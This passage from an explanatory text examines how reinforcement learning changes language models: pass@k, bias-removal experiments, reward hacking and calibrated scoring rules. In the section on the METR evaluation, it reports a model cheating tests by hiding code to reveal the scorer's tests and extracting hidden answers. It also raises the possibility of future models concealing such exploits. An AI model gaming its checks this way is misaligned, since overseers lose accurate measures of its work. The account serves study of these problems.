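R1 did worse than R1-Zero on the olympiad and the science questions, as one would expect if human-style reasoning hurt performance. But it did slightly better on AIME and much better at programming, and the two models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the examples. R1-Zero shows that a pretrained model can learn to reason well without human solutions, but the comparison doesn't establish whether those solutions would have made it reason worse.

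### Counting what a model can do at all

Reward may have taught R1-Zero new abilities, or it may have made the model do more often what its base model could already do occasionally. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models*, a survey by Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), describes this as an open debate. Much of the debate depends on a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds.

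If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a model solves each of a test's ten problems on 5 per cent of attempts before training. After training, it solves eight of them on 60 per cent of attempts but can never solve the other two.

| Attempts per problem | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 48% |
| 10 | 40% | 80% |
| 100 | 99% | 80% |

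The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but the original model can solve more of the problems given enough attempts. To estimate pass@k, researchers collect more than k answers to each problem and calculate how often a random selection of k would include a correct one. If one of four answers is correct, for example, three of the six possible pairs include it, so pass@2 is 50 per cent.

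Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this measure to compare base models with versions trained on verifiable rewards. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models usually caught up and overtook them after tens or hundreds. In one experiment, they followed a model with seven billion parameters through training and tested it on new mathematics problems:

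| Training steps | Solved with 1 attempt | Solved with 256 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On AIME 2024, the same base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once in up to 1,024 attempts. A version that another team trained with rewards solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes a model give correct answers more often but doesn't create new ways of reasoning. By contrast, a model trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model did better than its base model at every number of attempts.

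With so many attempts, a model can also be right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. They found that the base model had produced at least one valid solution to five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model to four of six. They also found the same overall pattern in coding, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

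Their results are more mixed than their conclusion suggests. On an easier mathematics test, models trained with each of the six methods they compared did slightly better than the base model even with 256 attempts, by at most 1.2 percentage points. In a sample of coding problems, the trained model solved one that its base model had not.

### New abilities or more frequent ones

One reply is that the training runs were too short. Mingjie Liu and others argue in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the range of problems a model can solve. Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained for much longer would eventually overtake the base model. In their experiment, the trained model fell further behind as training continued, but the experiment ended after 450 steps, while R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400.

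Another reply is that a model can build a new ability out of steps it can already perform. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reward does this by improving simple subtasks until the model can combine them into solutions that its base model lacked. Suppose a model gets each step of a ten-step problem right 30 per cent of the time. It will get all ten right about six times in a million, too rarely to learn from whole solutions. If training on easier problems raises the success rate for each step to 90 per cent, the model will solve the problem 35 per cent of the time. Whether this looks like a new ability depends on whether one examines the steps, which the base model could already perform, or the whole solution, which it almost never produced.

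This disagreement is partly about what "new" means. A language model usually gives every possible text some probability, however small, so with unlimited attempts it could write any solution. Yue and colleagues accept this but argue for judging a model by what it can do in a realistic number of attempts, and by that standard the ten-step solution is new.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a model with four billion parameters on 120 AIME problems before and after reward training. Reward training raised its accuracy with one attempt from 10.3 to 19.8 per cent, but with 256 attempts the trained and base models were almost level, at 61.4 and 61.6 per cent.

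They then had the base model write the answers, but wherever the two models disagreed about the most likely next token, they inserted the trained model's choice. These substitutions occurred at only about 4 per cent of positions but recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain in accuracy. They also changed much of the text that followed, and the average answer became nearly twice as long.

Copying the trained model's style worked much less well. Making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, recovered 35 per cent of the gain. Inserting "Wait" at fixed points cut accuracy from 10 to 4.5 per cent, although the trained model used the word often. The benefit seems to depend on making the right choice at the right place, and an AI system can sound reflective without reasoning better.

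With 256 attempts, the two models combined solved 67.5 per cent of the problems. This was clearly more than the trained model solved alone, but the advantage over the base model could have been due to chance. So the trained model had learned choices that were useful beyond the answers it normally gave. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that these choices led to reasoning the base model could never have produced.

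Most of this evidence comes from models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, while R1-Zero has 671 billion. The evidence shows that existing abilities can account for much of the improvement in smaller models after fairly short training, but it doesn't establish a limit on what larger models or longer training can achieve.

Yue and colleagues suggest that language models might gain less from reward training than Go programs do because of pretraining. Pretraining lets a model find some correct answers among the vast number of possible texts, but it also keeps the model's attempts close to what it has already learned. As remedies, they propose better exploration and longer interaction with an environment, citing Silver and Sutton's essay in support.

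### What this means for removing a bias

If training mainly changes how often a model gives each answer, it can still remove many biases. For example, if a model avoids the conjunction fallacy on 5 per cent of attempts, reward can make the unbiased answer its usual one without teaching it anything new. But as the calculation for groups of eight showed, GRPO cannot reinforce the unbiased answer if it never appears in training.

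A model could produce some unbiased answers by combining separate steps. To ignore a file number, a valuation program might need to identify the number as irrelevant, estimate the price from the other facts, and keep to that estimate. A model that sometimes manages each step but almost never all three together could learn to combine them, as in the ten-step problem, but it would need training questions that reward the separate steps.

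Pass@k is a poor measure of whether a model can avoid a bias, because many bias tests offer only two options. A model choosing at random would pick the unbiased option at least once in ten attempts 99.9 per cent of the time. A better test is whether the model can give sound reasons for the unbiased answer and apply them to a new question.

The loss of variety could also make a bias permanent. In one of Yue and colleagues' comparisons, training increased the number of problems the model never solved. An unbiased answer that a model gives only occasionally could disappear in the same way, especially if it earns no more reward than the biased one.

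### When the check is not the truth

A verifiable reward confirms only what its check measures. In the example of the fleeing man, the more probable statement, "he fled", is also the shorter one. A model trained on such questions could earn full reward by always choosing the shorter statement. It would appear to have stopped committing the conjunction fallacy, but would fail on a question where the more probable statement was longer.

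In what researchers call reward hacking, a system exploits a flaw in the reward to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Rewards that check final answers can allow this. Yue and colleagues examined 25 difficult school-level problems that their trained model had answered correctly, and found two for which none of its correct answers had valid reasoning, though each would still have earned a full point in training.

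DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training questions because their correctness is hard to check automatically. It included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options, so a random guess earns the reward between 12.5 and 25 per cent of the time.

Tests for computer code can also miss errors. For one set of programming problems, Guo and colleagues had a language model generate candidate tests, then kept those that accepted known correct programs and caught flaws in known incorrect ones. This method selects tests for the mistakes that earlier programmers made, so a model that makes a different mistake may pass them all.

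DeepSeek avoided using neural networks to judge reasoning because it had found them easier to exploit than automatic checks. When it rewarded a model using a network that predicted how helpful people would find an answer, the predicted score kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming. A capable system may still find ways to fool automatic checks.

METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, found many attempts to do so when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR was trying to measure the model's 50 per cent time horizon. *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (eWeek, 2026) explains that this is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can run.

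METR counted GPT-5.6 Sol as cheating when it exploited a bug in the test environment or used a method the task didn't allow. In one case, the model hid code in an early submission to reveal the tests that METR would use to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested in the same set-up.

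| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, although they differ only in how the model's behaviour was scored.

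If a check used in training makes the same mistake, it will reward cheating. Suppose a model solves a task honestly 20 per cent of the time, but an exploit passes the check 90 per cent of the time. At one point per pass, the exploit earns 0.7 points more on average, so training will strengthen it. The middle form of the claim also predicts this, because honest work earns less.

METR's evaluation documents exploitation of scoring but doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused it. METR notes that prompts and task wording can also affect how often a model cheats. To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, researchers would need to compare the same model before and after that training, on the same tasks and with the same instructions.

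METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was easy to see, but warned that a future model with fewer visible problems might have learned to avoid detection. If a developer penalises only the exploits it catches, the model still earns full reward for the others. A penalty for visible bias could fail in the same way if a model stopped mentioning the file number in its reasoning but the number still affected its estimate.

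## Experiments that train a specific bias out of a language model

Two teams have used language models to test the weak form of the claim, that reward can remove a particular bias. Schmied and colleagues targeted bad habits in choosing between buttons, and Wang and colleagues targeted deference to majority opinion. Both teams weakened the bias, but neither removed it.

### Greedy choices and copied choices

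Schmied and colleagues call the Gemma 2 models' tendency to return to the best button they had found so far "greediness". The models explored more when they wrote out their reasoning first. Without this step, all three model sizes tried only about a quarter of the ten buttons.

The smallest model also tended to copy repeated choices. Schmied and colleagues took short histories of random button presses, repeated the last press up to 100 times, and asked the model for its next choice. The two-billion-parameter model copied the repeated button up to 96 per cent of the time, even though the history contained a better one. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14 per cent of the time, but was greedy instead. Schmied and colleagues suspect that the copying comes from pretraining, where continuing a pattern is often the right prediction. If so, it is the kind of inherited fault that Silver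 and Sutton expect reward to correct.

Schmied and colleagues also compared the largest model's reasoning with its choices. They told it to use a standard method called Upper Confidence Bound, which scores each button by its average payoff plus a bonus that is larger for buttons it has seldom pressed, and chooses the button with the highest score. The model worked out the right button 87 per cent of the time, but then often pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried.

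The paper gives two figures for how often the model made the greedy choice after reasoning correctly, 58 per cent in the detailed results and 64 per cent in the introduction. A figure caption suggests a third, 67 per cent. It describes the 87 per cent as the sum of a row in a table of outcomes. If the 58 per cent is one entry in that row, it is a share of all presses and equals 67 per cent of those that followed correct reasoning. The discrepancy doesn't affect the main finding, because the model chose the right button only 21 per cent of the time and the greedy one roughly three times as often on any reading. Sound written reasoning is therefore poor evidence that a model's choices are free of a bias.

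### What reward changed

Schmied and colleagues then trained the two smaller models, with two and nine billion parameters, on a pool of 512 bandit tasks of 50 turns each. At every turn the model wrote some brief reasoning and chose a button. Its reward was the payoff, minus 5 points if it failed to name a valid button. A weak penalty also discouraged it from drifting away from the reference model.

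Both models earned more after training. The share of the ten buttons that the smaller model tried fell over the first 10,000 updates, but after 30,000 it was about 12 percentage points higher than before training. When one button was repeated up to ten times in the history, the share of choices that copied it fell from 70 to 35 per cent.

The model still copied too often after many repetitions. This may be partly because no training task lasted more than 50 turns, so the model never saw the same button 90 times in a row and never lost reward for copying it.

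The models also still explored much less than UCB. Adding a point of reward for each new button pressed raised the share of buttons tried from 50 to 70 per cent. Making the model press every button once at the start improved results most, and brought the largest model close to UCB without any training. The models could evidently use the evidence once they had it, but didn't collect enough on their own.

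Supervised training on UCB's choices matched UCB's performance, but training with plain reward did not. This counts somewhat against the expectation that reward beats imitation, although the model was imitating a good algorithm rather than people.

It is also hard to say how much of the greediness was an error. With 20 buttons and 50 turns, the larger untrained models lost less reward than UCB, because UCB spent so much of the short game exploring. Schmied and colleagues treat this as an artefact of the time limit. But a player with only 50 turns should take the limit into account, so the number of buttons tried does not by itself measure bias.

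The smallest model also improved at noughts and crosses. Its average result against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Against a strong search program, it went from losing almost every game to drawing. These results depended on a list of legal moves in the prompt. Without it, the average against the random opponent reached only 0.45.

### Training that made a model greedier

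In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) later found what looks like the opposite effect. They trained Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models on tasks with five buttons, using prompts that summarised how often the model had pressed each button and the average reward from each. The table shows results for the seven-billion-parameter model over 64 test runs of 300 turns.

| Player | First 50 presses that went to the best-looking button | Presses of the truly best button | Runs that never pressed the best button after turn 150 |
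| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained model | 49% | 63% | 0 |
| Trained on payoffs | 78% | 80% | 3 |
| Rewarded for matching UCB | 85% | 86% | 6 |
| UCB | 83% | 81% | 3 |
| Always the best-looking button | 90% | 72% | 16 |

Training on reward made the Qwen model greedier but made Gemma explore more. The two models started with different faults: Gemma settled too early, while the untrained Qwen model chose the button with the highest observed average less than half the time, even when it was shown the averages. Both results are consistent with the middle form of the claim, because reward pushed each model towards whatever earned more reward, not towards exploration for its own sake.

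Chen and colleagues warn that training also made models more likely to abandon the best button for good. For the model trained on payoffs, the evidence is thin, since it did so in three runs of 64, the same number as UCB. The case is stronger for the model that earned reward by matching UCB's choices. Chen and colleagues read its written reasoning and found that it had settled on a slightly different formula:

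UCB: average payoff + C × √(log t / n)

Trained model: average payoff + C × √(log(n + 1) / n)

Here t is the number of turns so far, n is the number of times the player has pressed that button, and C is a constant, which Chen and colleagues set at 0.5. If a player has pressed a button once and had bad luck, the button's bonus in UCB grows from 0.76 at turn 10 to 1.19 at turn 300, so UCB will probably press it again. In the trained model's formula, the bonus stays at 0.42 however long the button goes unused. The model may therefore never press the button again after one unlucky result, which is the hot stove effect.

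On average, the same model still chose the best button more often than UCB did. Training on average reward allows an occasional permanent mistake if the usual result is slightly better, and a tester who looked only at the average would miss such mistakes.

Newer models can also keep choosing a button after it loses. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) tested DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1. On settings that allowed little randomness, they switched buttons after only 3 to 9 per cent of losses. Training on coloured buttons also doesn't expose a model to misleading names, a source of bias that could matter more in practice. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, gave the options meaningful names and found that models explored less. This improved results when the names fitted the payoffs and severely harmed them when they didn't.

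### Making majority opinion useless

Wang and colleagues trained against a bias that looks more like a human one. They took questions from MMLU-Pro, a collection of difficult exam questions, and kept one right and one wrong answer for each. They then added claims such as "90% of people believe option X is better", which supported the right answer half the time. The training set had 4,637 questions in mathematics, physics, law and chemistry, and the main test used 432 questions in biology, computing, economics and health.

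Epistemic Independence Training (EIT) adds up three rewards. The model earns 0.1 points for setting out its reasoning in the required format and 1 point for a correct answer. Under the third reward, it gains 0.5 points for resisting a wrong majority and loses 0.5 for following one. If the majority is right, the model loses 0.3 points for going against it but gains nothing extra for agreeing.

One example asks for the smallest perfect square with three different prime factors and offers 900 and 100. The answer is 900, which is 2² × 3² × 5², while 100 has only two prime factors. The prompt adds that 61 people believe the answer is 900. With that majority, or with one that favoured 100, a model that keeps to the format would earn the following:

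| | Answers 900 | Answers 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority favours 900 | 1.1 | −0.2 |
| Majority favours 100 | 1.6 | −0.4 |

Under this reward, a model that is unsure of the answer should lean against the majority, because a right answer is worth 2.0 points more than a wrong one when the majority misleads, but only 1.3 points more when the majority is right. This differs slightly from Wang and colleagues' claim that the best policy must ignore the majority entirely. A model with no idea of the answer would average 0.35 points by always following the majority and 0.7 by always opposing it. To earn the most, a model should choose the majority's option only if it is more than about 61 per cent confident that the option is right.

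A reward for correct answers alone would have no such tilt. It should also eventually discourage deference, because deferring to a majority that is right half the time reduces the reward. But when Wang and colleagues tried it, the results were indistinguishable from those of the untrained model. When they removed only the majority-based reward, the share of answers that stayed the same under a misleading majority fell from 80.0 to 65.8 per cent, barely above the 63.6 per cent measured before training.

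Rewarding correctness alone didn't remove the bias. This result bears most directly on Silver and Sutton's argument, because correctness is the closest thing to a grounded reward in the experiment. But the training lasted only about 200 steps, which may have been too few to show an effect.

The reward that worked required the designers to know both the right answer to every question and which option the cue favoured, so they had to identify the bias before they could train against it. *From Inertia to Objectivity* (2026) follows a similar approach with AI research agents. It applies the reward to a single decision, just after the agent's first web search, where the targeted bias appears. The paper argues that this gives a clearer signal than judging the final answer, but it also requires the designers to know in advance where the bias appears.

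### How much deference remained

On the main test, EIT raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, from 70.1 to 83.3 per cent when the majority was wrong. Without EIT, models from the same family with 8 and 14 billion parameters scored 72.5 and 75.2 per cent. The share of unchanged answers was similar across three training runs with different random starting points.

Some of this gain is unrelated to majorities, because the model also got better at answering questions without any cue, as one might expect after practice on thousands of exam questions in the same format. Subtracting accuracy when the majority is wrong from accuracy when it is right isolates the effect of the cue. The model can also be compared with a version that Wang and colleagues trained by supervised learning, on worked examples of correct reasoning in the presence of a cue.

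| Qwen3-4B | Untrained | Supervised | EIT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Validation questions** | | | |
| No cue | 66.2% | 75.4% | 80.8% |
| Majority right | 71.3% | 76.4% | 78.3% |
| Majority wrong | 63.3% | 72.4% | 68.7% |
| Effect of the cue (points) | 8.0 | 4.0 | 9.6 |
| **Test questions** | | | |
| No cue | 77.0% | 82.0% | 84.4% |
| Majority right | 83.8% | 85.2% | 91.9% |
| Majority wrong | 70.1% | 80.5% | 83.3% |
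| Effect of the cue (points) | 13.7 | 4.7 | 8.6 |

By this measure, EIT reduced the cue's effect by about a third on the test questions but slightly increased it on the validation questions, which came from the subjects used in training. Supervised training left a smaller effect than EIT did on both sets. It also scored 3.7 points higher than EIT on the validation questions where the majority was wrong, although there were only 246 of those and the difference could be due to chance. EIT's lead of 2.8 points on the test could also be due to chance.

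EIT has a clearer advantage in stability. On the test, the model trained with EIT kept the same answer under a misleading majority 80.0 per cent of the time, against 68.8 per cent for the model given supervised training. But a model that changes its answers at random will also score badly on stability, even if the majority has no influence on it. The supervised model seems to have been erratic in this way, since its answers often changed while its accuracy hardly did. In the smaller version, with 1.7 billion parameters, supervised training cut accuracy on test questions without a cue from 84.3 to 52.1 per cent, close to guessing, while EIT left it at about 85 per cent.

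Wang and colleagues think supervised training only teaches a model to sound independent. In 50 sampled answers, the supervised model used phrases about thinking for itself 89 per cent of the time but drew on relevant knowledge in only 12 per cent. On the question about perfect squares, it wrote that popular opinion should not influence it, then chose 100 without factorising anything. The EIT model drew on relevant knowledge in 87 per cent of its answers. The researchers' explanation is tentative because the two methods differ in several ways. The table is another reason for caution, because the larger supervised model answered 82 per cent of the test questions correctly when given no cue, regardless of what its written reasoning contained.

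Wang and colleagues also checked whether EIT had made the model reject good advice, by giving it genuine expert endorsements of the right answer. These raised accuracy from 77.3 to 84.7 per cent before training and from 76.7 to 89.3 per cent after it, so the trained model relied on correct endorsements more than the untrained one did. This is reassuring for users, but it conflicts with the paper's own standard that the answer should be the same with the cue as without it.

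### From a trained bias to an untrained one

To test whether training against one bias also reduces others, Wang and colleagues trained a model on majority claims alone, then tested it on appeals to authority, irrelevant distractions and the order of the answers. If reward could only remove the biases it targeted, it would be little help against biases that nobody has noticed.

Their largest reported gain is for distractions, such as a remark that someone enjoys Italian cooking. On the test set, accuracy with misleading distractions rose from 45.9 to 85.0 per cent. The starting figure is doubtful because the untrained model's four results for distractions are almost identical in the validation and test tables, although the two sets contain different questions from different subjects. Its results for every other cue differ between the tables, so someone may have copied the distraction numbers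 from one to the other. The printed examples of distractions also don't favour either option, so it is unclear what makes one misleading. The improvement was much smaller on other question sets. The share of unchanged answers rose by 0.3 points on a set of medical questions, where it was already 96 per cent, and by 7 points when the original exam questions kept all ten options.

The evidence for authority bias is more believable, though the gains are more modest. On the main test, the share of answers that stayed the same despite a misleading expert claim rose from 68.5 to 72.9 per cent. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, it rose from 32.7 to 51.2 per cent. The bias remained strong on HellaSwag after training. The trained model answered 85 per cent of the questions correctly without a cue, but only 43 per cent when an expert supposedly favoured the wrong answer.

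EIT did not reliably reduce the model's preference for the first answer. Before training, the model was right 93.2 per cent of the time on the test when the correct answer came first and 47.7 per cent when it came second. After EIT the figures were 90.4 and 40.9 per cent, so the gap grew from 45.5 to 49.5 points. On the validation questions the gap fell by about half, from 51.3 to 24.8 points, so the training may have reduced the preference only in the subjects it covered. If the right answer came second in about half the training questions, the preference persisted even though it was losing the model a lot of reward. The middle form predicts that longer training would gradually reduce it, but this run was too short to test that.

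The supervised model is not a useful comparison here. The paper reports the same accuracy for it in both positions in every case, which looks more like one overall figure entered twice than a complete absence of bias.

Other methods have also produced transfer between biases. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) trained a model to reason the same way whether or not a prompt contained a biasing cue. Training on one bias reduced biased reasoning on eight others. The trainers didn't need to know the right answers, but they did need a version of each prompt without the cue. The method therefore can't be used on bias from the order of answer options, because the options have to appear in some order. *Debias It Yourself* (2026) reports that training on gender bias also reduced other kinds of social prejudice.

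*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) suggests why transfer is partial. The study looked for the pattern of internal activity associated with each of several biasing cues, then altered that pattern to correct the model's answers. A correction built for one bias recovered some of the right answers lost to another, but in both models tested, each bias responded best to its own correction. Some biases overlapped in one model but not in the other. A trainer therefore can't assume that training out one bias will also remove another that looks similar to a person.

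### Anchoring, framing and sunk cost

These experiments support the weak form of the claim for two biases, copying a repeated choice and deferring to a claimed majority. In both cases the trainer knew the payoffs or the right answers and had set up the training to penalize the bias. Wang and colleagues list anchoring and framing among the biases they did not test, and Schmied and colleagues worked only with games and recommendation tasks.

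*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) changes the RLHF objective so that raters' cognitive biases have less influence on the reward model, and evaluates the method on two datasets designed to elicit such biases. The method targets errors that enter through human ratings, and does not address whether a reward for correct answers would remove them.

Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, found that reasoning models were less prone to anchoring in simulated price negotiations. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) describes earlier work in which two reasoning models resisted framing better than other models but showed no comparable gain on other biases. These are comparisons between finished models, and reasoning models differ from ordinary ones in much more than their reward, so neither result shows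 that reward training was responsible.

A direct experiment on anchoring would be easy to build. Trainers could put an arbitrary number in front of questions with known numerical answers and reward the model for accuracy. The numbers would have to be unrelated to the true values, or the model would learn, correctly, to follow them. With two options, a cue that is right half the time is useless, but numerical anchors that are too high half the time and too low half the time can still be very informative if they are always close to the true value.

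The sunk cost fallacy is harder to train against, because many decisions about whether to continue or abandon a project have no correct answer that a trainer can look up. A trainer could instead use a simulated business and reward the model according to the profit earned after each decision. Past spending would have to vary independently of the project's prospects, for the same reason as the anchors.

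## Overconfidence and the choice of scoring rule

Overconfidence is easier to train against than the sunk cost fallacy, because a trainer can compare a model's stated probabilities with what turned out to be true. But the result depends heavily on the reward. In one experiment, researchers trained the same model by the same method with two different rewards, and one made it more overconfident while the other made it much less so.

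### Why one point for a right answer encourages guessing

Training on verifiable rewards usually gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model's best guess has a 30 per cent chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday earns slightly more than 0 on average. A guess never scores lower than "I don't know", and it scores higher on average unless it is certain to be wrong.

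In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this kind of scoring helps explain why language models state falsehoods with confidence. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Some of these errors come from pretraining. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model will probably get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know" instead, but the tests developers compete on discourage that. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and one gave partial credit.

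"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model how confident it must be before it answers, and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. For a threshold t, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). At a threshold of 75 per cent the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). An answer with probability p of being right then earns p − 3(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only if p is more than 0.75.

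Scoring only whether answers are right also does not reward a model for stating its confidence honestly. An answer gets the same score whether the model adds "I'm 60 per cent sure" or "I'm certain", so without a penalty for diverging from the reference model, its stated confidence can drift as a side effect of other changes.

OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the model's probabilities for multiple-choice answers were well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Drift may not fully explain this, since human raters who like confident answers can reward overconfidence directly.

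### The Brier score

Stated confidence will improve under training only if it affects the reward. The Brier score does this by taking the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. If a claim has a true chance p and the model states q, then:

expected penalty = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

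The first term on the right doesn't depend on q. The second is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the expected penalty is lowest when the model outputs the true probability.

Suppose the true chance is 70 per cent. A model that states 70 per cent has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. A model that states 95 per cent has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.9025, or 0.2725. The overconfident model scores better seven times in ten, but it loses so much on the other three that its average penalty is higher.

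Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. Small changes to the rule can destroy the property. If the penalty were the gap instead of its square, then for a claim with a 70 per cent chance of being true, stating 70 per cent would bring an average penalty of 0.42, while stating 100 per cent would bring only 0.30. Training on that penalty would push the model towards certainty about everything more likely than not.

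The Brier score also has a loophole when the model chooses the answer as well as the probability. If a model answers that the capital of France is Oslo and gives this a probability of 0 per cent, it incurs no penalty. The reward must therefore also include points for correct answers.

### Training with a calibration reward

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) gave a model 1 point for a right answer and subtracted the Brier penalty. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model honestly states p as its confidence, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². An answer with a 70 per cent chance of being right therefore earns 0.49 on average, one with a 40 per cent chance earns 0.16, and a deliberately wrong one earns nothing. The model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly.

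Damani and colleagues prove that other proper scores also work if they are bounded, meaning that the penalty has a maximum. The logarithmic score, a common alternative, has no maximum penalty. With that score, an honest answer with a 50 per cent chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, so a deliberately wrong answer at 0 per cent confidence, which earns 0, would score better.

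The main experiment used the pretrained model Qwen2.5-7B and 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a set in which each answer depends on facts from two paragraphs. Damani and colleagues removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They trained one copy on correctness alone and another on correctness plus calibration, then tested both on HotpotQA and six other sets, including trivia, mathematics and science.

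Calibration error here is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across ten bands of answers, sorted by stated confidence and weighted by the number of answers in each. An error of 0.37 means that stated confidence was off by 37 percentage points on average.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Untrained | Correctness reward | Correctness and calibration reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA: accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
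| HotpotQA: calibration error | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Six other sets: accuracy | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Six other sets: calibration error | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

The correctness reward improved calibration on HotpotQA, but seemingly only because the model got more answers right. A model that always claimed 100 per cent confidence would have a calibration error equal to its share of wrong answers. For the model trained on correctness, the two figures were the same, at 0.37 on HotpotQA and 0.46 on the other sets, so it must have claimed near-certainty almost every time. If the untrained model was too confident in every band, its average confidence was its accuracy plus its calibration error, or about 93 per cent in both settings. The correctness reward therefore seems to have raised the model's confidence in both.

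This result is expected, because the reward gap was zero and Damani and colleagues trained without a penalty for straying from the reference model, so nothing kept the model's confidence from drifting. A second experiment, on 15,000 mathematics problems, gave a similar pattern. Correctness training lowered the calibration error on mathematics from 0.39 to 0.26 but raised it on other tasks from 0.45 to 0.49. With the calibration reward, the errors were 0.10 and 0.25 respectively, and accuracy on mathematics was almost the same.

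The comparison is slightly unfair because the correctness-trained model was not asked for a confidence figure until the test, while the calibration-trained model had learned to write an analysis of its uncertainty first. But when Damani and colleagues asked the correctness-trained model for the same analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the calibration-trained model to skip the analysis, its error rose only to 0.09. Most of the improvement therefore came from training with the new reward.

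Much less of the improvement carried over to new tasks. The error there was 0.21, about half the untrained model's but seven times the error on HotpotQA. On some unfamiliar questions, the model was also so confident in several mutually exclusive answers that their probabilities added up to more than 100 per cent. A money pump exploits this kind of incoherence, which survived training because the reward scored each answer separately.

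### Forecasting real events

Forecasting comes close to the grounded reward that Silver and Sutton recommend, because events determine the reward rather than a rater or an answer key. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. A second round added 100,000 computer-generated questions. The model read news headlines from before the forecast date and gave a probability, and its reward was the negative of the Brier score.

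The first attempt with GRPO produced overconfident forecasts despite the proper scoring rule. The model put 39 per cent of its forecasts below 10 per cent or above 90 per cent, many of them at exactly 0 or 100. Some events are that predictable, but in one answer the model gave a probability of 1 and added "unless I'm missing something", which is inconsistent with certainty.

Turtel and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to the step in which GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose an event has a 90 per cent chance, and half the answers in a group say 90 per cent while the other half say 100. If the event happens, the answers at 100 per cent earn 0.01 points more than the others. If it doesn't, they earn 0.19 less. On average they earn 0.01 less, as they should under a proper score. But after dividing by the standard deviation, the better half scores +1 and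 the worse half −1 in either case. The answers at 100 per cent then score +1 nine times in ten and −1 once, an average of +0.8, so training pushes the model towards certainty.

When the researchers stopped dividing by the standard deviation, only 8 per cent of forecasts fell in the extreme ranges, but the model sometimes wrote gibberish or switched into Chinese. They then added penalties for nonsense and also tried ReMax, another method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table gives results on 1,265 later questions. Always forecasting 50 per cent would give a Brier score of 0.25.

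| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model before this training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

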